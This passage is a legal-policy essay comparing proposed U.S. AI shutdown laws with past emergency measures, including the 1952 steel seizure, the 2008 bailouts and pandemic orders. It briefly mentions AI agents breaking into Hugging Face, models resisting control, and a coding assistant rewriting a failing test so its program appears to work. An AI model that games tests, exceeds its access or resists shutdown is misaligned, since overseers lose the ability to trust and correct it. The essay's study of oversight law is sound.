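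Senate negotiators have discussed a draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Blocking a model's release is easier than withdrawing a product, because no customers depend on the model yet. But a power to block releases has no effect on a model that a company never plans to release.

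A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI development and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Under the ban, officials would not need to prove that a particular incident had happened. They would have to decide whether a system counted as superintelligent, perhaps before anyone had built one, and they would still need a way to stop a company that disagreed.

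H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. By early October it had at least eleven cosponsors, including the Republicans Moran and Anna Paulina Luna, according to PolicyRisk. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. He will join the House Democratic leadership in January, when his party takes control.

### Evidence, decision-makers, time limits and review

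An emergency law has to settle how much evidence an official needs before acting. H.R. 9917 requires that an incident has already happened, whereas the FAA needs only an opinion that an emergency exists. Requiring an incident protects companies from alarmist officials, but it would prevent officials from acting before the first disaster. With AI, the official might also be unsure whose model was responsible. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a paper by researchers at Georgetown University, advises officials to establish where the incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls the relevant switch. Nobody outside OpenAI had that information on the weekend of the breach.

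A reasonable compromise would be to require stronger evidence for more severe orders. A credible risk might justify suspending some accounts or disconnecting an agent from the internet for a day, while a full shutdown would require proof of serious harm or of a model resisting control. H.R. 9917 already has graduated measures, but it requires the same kind of past incident for all of them.

Lawmakers also have to choose who can order a shutdown. A Cabinet secretary is accountable to the president but may know little about AI and may be hard to reach at night. Sliney was a middle manager, and his rank probably saved time. CISA knows a great deal about hacking, but the government's main team for testing AI models is at the Commerce Department. Lawmakers could let a senior specialist order a stop for 24 or 48 hours and require the secretary to confirm anything longer. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier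 (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

H.R. 9917 sets no limit on how long an order lasts. The FAA's order against the 737 MAX had no end date either, but Boeing knew it had to fix a particular piece of software and get the fix approved. An AI company might not know what would satisfy the secretary. Securities law has a better model, since the Securities and Exchange Commission can suspend trading in a stock on its own authority for only ten business days. An AI order that lapsed after a similar period, unless the government persuaded a judge to extend it, would still last long enough for a fast-moving emergency.

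Court review before an order gives the company more protection but takes time. The delay can be short, as it is with search warrants, but a judge who must decide quickly after hearing only from the government is unlikely to refuse. Review afterwards is more thorough but can come too late, as it would have for the June order. Under H.R. 9917, the company must start the case and stay shut in the meantime. If the government instead had to go to court within a few days and prove its case there, it could still act almost as quickly, and the company would not have to sue an official whose goodwill it needs.

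### Political abuse and vague triggers

Many critics fear that officials would use a kill switch to punish companies they dislike. They can point to the June export order against Anthropic and to the August ruling, summarized by Faegre Drinker (2026), that the Pentagon's designation of the company was unconstitutional retaliation. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk.

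Supporters can reply that officials did both of these things without a shutdown statute. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for using it. A statute would give judges a written standard to apply. This reply is convincing only if the new power replaces the improvised ones, but H.R. 9917 has no clause making it the only route to a shutdown. A secretary who could not show a covered incident could still ask the Commerce Department to send another letter. Congress could prevent this by forbidding officials to use export law to stop Americans from using a model.

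The triggers in H.R. 9917 are broader than they need to be, which makes abuse easier. A coding assistant that rewrites a failing test so that its program appears to work is arguably pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. That could count as a loss of control under the bill, whose definition sets no minimum level of harm. An official who wanted a pretext could probably find a covered incident at any large developer. The rule that orders must be proportionate helps, since no reasonable secretary could shut down a model over a rewritten test, but the company would have to obey first and make that argument afterward. The definition would be much safer if it also required unauthorized access to other people's systems, or a real prospect of serious injury or damage.

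Aviation law has a far vaguer trigger but has caused less worry. The FAA has applied its standard for decades to a well-understood technology, and the airlines usually share its interest in avoiding crashes. An AI regulator would start with neither advantage, so Congress has good reason to write a narrower test for it, although one that required ten deaths before the regulator could act would be too narrow.

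### Users, speech and open models

A sudden shutdown could badly hurt hospitals, banks and other organizations that run important work on a model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern for businesses, and TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* suggests they write intervention terms into their contracts before any law requires them. The bill only partly addresses the problem, because it doesn't require users to have a fallback of their own. The secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability, and could ask companies to prepare backup systems or earlier versions of a model.

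The 2001 grounding was safe because every plane had a runway within reach. An order to shut down an AI model would need a similar safeguard, such as an older model that takes over automatically, or an hour's warning for users whose work affects people's safety. These precautions would also help when models go offline because of ordinary faults.

The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* takes the objection further and argues that the switch itself would cause disaster. The argument has some merit, because a hacker or foreign government that gained control of a shutdown mechanism could turn off much of an economy at once. But the danger depends on the design. Under H.R. 9917, officials would send an order and each company would keep its own controls, so there would be no master switch to steal. A chip that stopped working unless it received a regular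 signal from the authorities would be much riskier. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests such a chip in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*.

Free speech is a harder objection to assess because the law is unsettled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Other judges may disagree, and users have a right to receive information whoever or whatever produces it. The government would have a fairly strong case for stopping a model that broke into computers, because it would be regulating conduct, but a much weaker one for stopping a model that gave out dangerous or unwelcome information. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to go to court promptly and prove their case. A shutdown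 law with the same requirement would be more likely to survive a free-speech challenge.

No shutdown order can recall copies of an open model once people have downloaded its weights. H.R. 9917 mostly avoids the issue. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu defended the bill by pointing to hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). A big cloud company that earned enough from hosting an open model might qualify as a covered operator, but someone running a copy on their own machines would not.

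Governments can still act against some open copies. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that cutting off a system is probably trivial locally, but "an almost impossible thing to do" worldwide. An order to a cloud company could shut down the copies on its servers, and Feldgoise and colleagues note that other interventions can block network addresses or disconnect individual chips. These measures would work against a model that needs a large data center, but hardly at all against one that runs on a few computers in another country.

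The other approach is to act before release. S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill that Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing program, and it counts publishing an open model as deployment. The decision would therefore come before publication, after which nobody can stop every copy. But the bill would delay many harmless models, and it would not bind foreign developers who publish theirs from abroad.

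## What the cases share and where they differ

In this table, "time to act" starts with the event or request that prompted officials to act. "Time to a court's answer" runs from the day a measure took effect to the main ruling on whether it was lawful.

| Case | Power wanted | Text relied on | Time to act | Time to a court's answer | Result | Legislature's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
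| Steel seizure, 1952 | Seize and run the mills | None ("inherent power") | Hours before a strike | 55 days | Mills returned | No action |
| Loan to Mexico, 1995 | Lend $20 billion | Exchange Stabilization Fund, 1934 | 19 days | No ruling | Mexico repaid | Conditions on further aid |
| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Lend | Section 13(3), 1932 | No loan | No ruling | Bankruptcy | Bailout law in October |
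| AIG, 2008 | Lend $85 billion, take 79.9% of shares | Section 13(3), 1932 | 4 days | 6 years 9 months, then vacated | Government kept the stake | Ban on such loans, 2010 |
| Money market funds, 2008 | Guarantee | Exchange Stabilization Fund, 1934 | 3 days | No ruling | No claims | Accepted it, banned a repeat |
| Eviction ban, 2020–21 | Forbid evictions | Public Health Service Act, 1944 | 6 weeks | 356 days | Blocked | One-month extension, then nothing |
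| Workplace vaccine rule, 2021 | Compel vaccination or testing | Occupational Safety and Health Act, 1970 | 8 weeks | 69 days | Blocked | No law passed |
| New Zealand lockdown, 2020 | Confine people to their homes | Health Act, 1956 | 2 days | 146 days | First nine days unlawful | New act after 48 days |
| England's lockdown, 2020 | Confine people to their homes | Public Health Act, 1984 | 3 days | 250 days | Upheld | Approval after 39 days |
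| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | Direct a supplier, then exclude it | Defense Production Act (threatened), two procurement laws | 3 days | 181 and 210 days | Courts disagree | No law passed |
| Export order, June 2026 | Halt two AI models | Export law of 2018 and a military-intelligence rule | 1 day | No ruling | Withdrawn after 18 days | Bills pending |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | None sought | None | No order | No case | OpenAI stopped the tests | Shutdown bill introduced |

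The steel companies got the fastest final ruling, 55 days after Truman signed his order. The export order of June 2026 lasted 18 days. At the pace of the steel case, the Supreme Court would have ruled on the export order on 6 August, more than five weeks after officials withdrew it.

Judges can act sooner by issuing interim orders, but higher courts often suspend them. A district judge ruled against the steel seizure after 22 days, and the appeals court suspended that ruling the same day. The landlords who won before a district judge on 5 May 2021 waited another 113 days for the eviction ban to end. Employers did better, because an appeals court suspended the vaccine rule within days of its publication. The rule gave companies weeks to prepare, which probably helped the employers because the court could suspend it before it had changed much.

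### Where the missing power changed the decision

As far as the record shows, a lack of legal power stopped officials altogether in only one of these cases, when they let the eviction ban lapse for three days in the summer of 2021. More often, they acted anyway but changed their method. The New York Fed put AIG's shares in a trust, the Treasury limited its money market guarantee to roughly what its currency fund held, and the Commerce Department used a rule about foreigners to halt two AI models. Some of these workarounds did more harm than others. The trust inconvenienced hardly anybody, but the export order cut off users in allied countries with whom the government had no dispute.

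Truman ran the steel mills for 55 days, and the Labor Department enforced its vaccine rule for three days, before a court held them to the limits of their legal power.

In other cases, the obstacle was something other than the law. New Zealand's director-general of health had the power to confine people to their homes from the first day but failed to make the order. British ministers had two statutes to choose from. The fund's size limited the Mexican loan more than the fund's legal terms did. In July 2026, officials did not know whose agents had broken into Hugging Face. Lehman probably belongs in this group too, since officials would have refused its parent company a loan even with a clearer power, and it is the case where the law looks most like an excuse. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is impossible to classify, because no document from that week explains why he dropped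 it.

How officials use a power once a legislature grants it can help show whether lacking it had mattered. On 3 October 2008, Congress let the Treasury buy shares in banks. Eleven days later the Treasury announced that it would buy $250 billion worth, according to *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), by the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule. Such prompt use suggests that the lack of this power had mattered, although Treasury Secretary Paulson had originally asked to buy mortgage assets instead. In March 2020, Congress restored the power to guarantee money market funds, but the Treasury never used it, which suggests the opposite.

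### Lending and commanding

No ruling on the legality of the loans and guarantees in the table still stands, but judges ruled on every ban or command except the export order. This is probably because an order injures whoever receives it, while almost nobody has the right to sue over a loan. Alvarez and colleagues write that the AIG rescue was the only one of the Fed's emergency transactions to face a legal challenge.

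AIG's shareholders sued over the stake that the government took in the company, not over the loan. In that respect the rescue resembled a seizure, and Posner and Vermeule call the deal a loan in form but a purchase in substance. The explanation still holds for AIG if it is revised to say that people sue when a measure takes something from them without their agreement, whatever officials call it. The shareholders lost on appeal because the claim belonged to the company, so officials who have a board's consent are fairly safe.

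The export order is harder to explain. Anthropic was injured about as clearly as the steel companies were, but it negotiated with the Commerce Department and never sued. It had sued the Pentagon twice that spring, but by then the Pentagon had already cut it off. In June, Anthropic still needed the Commerce Department's permission to reopen.

The number of recipients also affects whether an order is challenged in court. The eviction ban applied to landlords across the country, and the vaccine rule to every employer with at least 100 staff, so someone was bound to sue. When an order goes to one company, that company is the natural plaintiff. If its board prefers to negotiate, the legal question may never reach a judge, unless a customer such as Legion LegalTech sues and continues the case after service returns. An order sent privately to a single company that needs the government's approval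 is therefore almost as unlikely to be challenged in court as a loan.

Requests are safer still for officials. When the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, there was no order for anybody to challenge.

### Thirteen days in 2008

A legislature can supply a missing power, and Congress did so quickly in 2008. Paulson's draft, made public on 20 September, would have let the Treasury spend $700 billion on mortgage-related assets without court review. Critics called it a blank check. House leaders of both parties, President George W. Bush and both candidates to succeed him backed an expanded version, but the House rejected it on 29 September by 228 votes to 205. The Dow Jones index fell 778 points that day. The Senate passed a revised bill with about $150 billion of tax breaks on 1 October. The House approved it on 3 October, and Bush signed it the same day.

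Thirteen days is very fast for a law of that size, but the Treasury had needed only three to improvise its guarantee of money market funds. Congress has occasionally moved faster, authorizing military force a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and passing an emergency banking act in eight hours in 1933. Before the 1933 vote, President Franklin Roosevelt had closed the banks by stretching a 1917 law on trading with the enemy, so depositors could not withdraw their money while Congress debated. His improvised legal theory had to last only until Congress acted. But a president cannot count on Congress to act quickly. In the summer of 2021, the House left for its recess as the eviction ban ran out.

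Haste also makes it hard to ask for the right power. By mid-November 2008, Paulson had given up on buying mortgage assets and was buying bank shares instead. He could change course because Congress had widened his draft to cover any financial instrument whose purchase he judged necessary for market stability. Under his original draft, he would probably have had to go back to Congress during the crisis.

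The broad wording soon let the Treasury rescue failing carmakers, which Congress had declined to approve. The White House had sought a separate law to help them, but the bill died, and the Treasury used bailout money in December 2008 and January 2009. The act covered financial institutions, which it defined as "any institution", including but not limited to banks, credit unions, securities dealers and insurers. Posner and Vermeule see no reasonable ground for a court to object. Carmakers ran lending businesses larger than many banks, and the collapse of those businesses would have reduced the supply of credit. They add that the bill's failure proves little, because legislators may have thought the Treasury already had the power.

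This argument works better for the carmakers' lending arms than for their factories. Every example in the definition is a financial business, and the requirement that an institution be "established and regulated" under American law seems to fit a bank much better than a car plant. The White House's request for a separate law suggests that officials also had doubts. Indiana pension funds that had lent to Chrysler raised the issue in 2009, but an appeals court held that they had no right to sue over the use of the bailout money. The Supreme Court later vacated that judgment as moot.

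The Obama administration continued to stretch statutes. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had a $30 billion limit on its exposure. The administration read this limit as allowing the FDIC to insure up to $850 billion, reasoning that the agency could always charge banks higher fees to cover its losses. Posner and Vermeule, who are usually sympathetic to executive power, call that reading questionable at best.

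### Does law restrain officials in an emergency?

Posner and Vermeule think that legal limits hardly constrain governments in a crisis. They borrow the idea that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a crisis from Carl Schmitt, a Weimar-era German jurist who later joined the Nazi party. Beforehand, legislators have little reason to spend time on a disaster that may never happen. Once it begins, they are too slow and know too little to manage it. Officials act first, under whatever old statute they can find, and then ask for more power. Congress trims the request and grants most of it. By the time judges rule, the measure has usually worked or failed.

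Posner and Vermeule think politics constrains presidents more than law does. Bush's approval ratings were above 80 percent after the attacks of 2001 but only in the 30s just before the financial crisis. They think this drop is mainly why his administration defied several statutes after the attacks but deferred to Congress in the financial crisis.

The loans and guarantees fit this theory well, and so do the old statutes and the export order of June 2026. Section 13(3) was 76 years old when the Fed used it for AIG, and so was the public health law when the CDC used it to stop evictions.

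The pandemic cases fit Posner and Vermeule's theory much less well. They wrote that a refusal by Congress to pass any bailout bill would have proved them wrong. In 2021 Congress refused to extend the eviction ban, and the Supreme Court ended it while the Delta variant was spreading. The Court later blocked the vaccine rule after 69 days, and in 1952 it had returned the steel mills to their owners during the Korean War. A defender of the theory could answer that fear of Covid-19 had faded by then, and that Posner and Vermeule expect judges to reassert themselves once fear fades. That may be partly true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a defender can always say that an emergency was over by the time the judges stepped in.

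American law has also changed since 2009. Posner and Vermeule thought a court might accept the Fed's reading of its own statute under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024.

Legislatures plan ahead more than these cases suggest, though usually for an emergency like the last one. Parliament rewrote England's public health law after SARS. After the attacks of 2001, Congress planned for absent Fed governors, which is why the Fed could lend to Bear Stearns with only four votes.

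Posner later gave the law more weight, arguing in an essay on the legal authority the Fed needs in a financial crisis that gaps in its powers had done harm. Such gaps can do harm only if officials at least sometimes obey the limits on their powers, which is hard to reconcile with the view that law hardly restrains them. Alvarez and colleagues make the same complaint from inside the government, writing that powers added during a crisis usually arrive too late and that granting them beforehand costs less. The panic of 1907 supports them. The executive branch had no power over banks, so the banker J.P. Morgan organized a private rescue. Congress later created the Federal Reserve so the country would not have to depend on someone like him.

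The best explanation for why officials stretch the law in some places and stop in others is Philip Wallach's view that they weigh legality together with public legitimacy. He calls the money market guarantee both the Treasury's most legally audacious move of the crisis and its most effective. In Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis*, he predicts that people will tend to accept improvisations that succeed. He is more critical of the response as a whole, which he calls "adhocracy" because officials never settled on clear principles. The New Rambler's *Review of TO THE EDGE* quotes his conclusion that officials "often sought legitimacy as an afterthought". But Wallach does not think the crisis produced the kind of all-powerful leader that Schmitt's ideas bring to mind.

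This helps to explain why Biden's own party pushed him in August 2021 to go further than his lawyers had been able to justify. But legitimacy is a poor guide for officials who must decide quickly, because the public judges an improvisation partly by how it turns out. If the money market guarantee had cost taxpayers tens of billions of dollars, the same legal argument would have looked reckless.

### Breaking the law openly

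In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Oren Gross proposes that officials who must break the law to prevent a disaster should do so and admit it. The public then ratifies or condemns what they did. Legislators might pass an act of indemnity, prosecutors might decline to bring charges, or voters might remove the officials from office. Gross wants the verdict to be uncertain in advance so that officials think harder before breaking the law.

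Gross is mainly trying to protect ordinary law from emergency measures. A government that stretches a statute can use the new reading again after the emergency ends, whereas an admitted violation leaves the statute as it was. An emergency can also last for decades. Christopher McCardle's *Extra-Positive Legal Measures* (2022) repeats one of Gross's examples, the state of emergency that Israel declared in 1948 and has never ended. Gross wrote about wars, rebellions and terrorism and set aside economic crises and natural disasters, so applying his proposal to loans and evictions goes further than he did.

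No official in these cases openly admitted to breaking the law, which is what Gross recommends. Biden came closest when he said that most scholars doubted the new eviction ban would survive, but his administration still issued it under the public health statute and defended it in court. Even Abraham Lincoln, one of Gross's historical models, denied having broken any law when he explained to Congress in July 1861 why he had let the army hold prisoners without review by a judge. Congress later approved his measures.

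Officials have good reasons not to admit that they lack legal authority. An admission would lose them the lawsuit and might expose their staff to personal claims. If the measure is an order, the recipient would also learn that it has no legal duty to obey. Gross's proposal could work when the government acts with its own money and staff, but hardly when it orders a private company to act.

Congress has come closer to Gross's scheme than any of these officials have. In the bailout law, it ratified the Treasury's improvised guarantee of money market funds without letting it become a precedent, because the same law prohibited another one.

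McCardle objects that people harmed by an illegal act deserve a final answer from a court, which a loose process of public approval cannot give them. McCardle would let officials act against a statute only if judges find the act consistent with fundamental constitutional principles. The people harmed would get a ruling, but it would probably take months. Judges would also have to apply principles much vaguer than the statutes they already disagree about.

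David Dyzenhaus, in *The Constitution of Law*, rejects the idea that an emergency puts officials outside the law. He argues that the rule of law protects the people affected by officials' decisions, and that judges, legislators and the executive must cooperate to uphold it. As McCardle explains, Dyzenhaus thinks Gross's approach would create a legal "black hole" in which the state acts without any authority. Dyzenhaus concedes in the same book that judges' record in emergencies is "at worst dismal, at best ambiguous".

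He also worries about measures that have some legal form but give people little real protection. The export order of June 2026 fits that description fairly well. It cited two legal provisions, and Anthropic could have sued. But the letter that lifted it set no criteria for bringing it back and offered no hearing.

The New Zealand case best supports Dyzenhaus. Insisting on legality there would have done little harm, since one more order on the first day would have made the whole lockdown lawful. It would have done far more harm in September 2008, when waiting for Congress would have meant two more weeks of withdrawals from money market funds.
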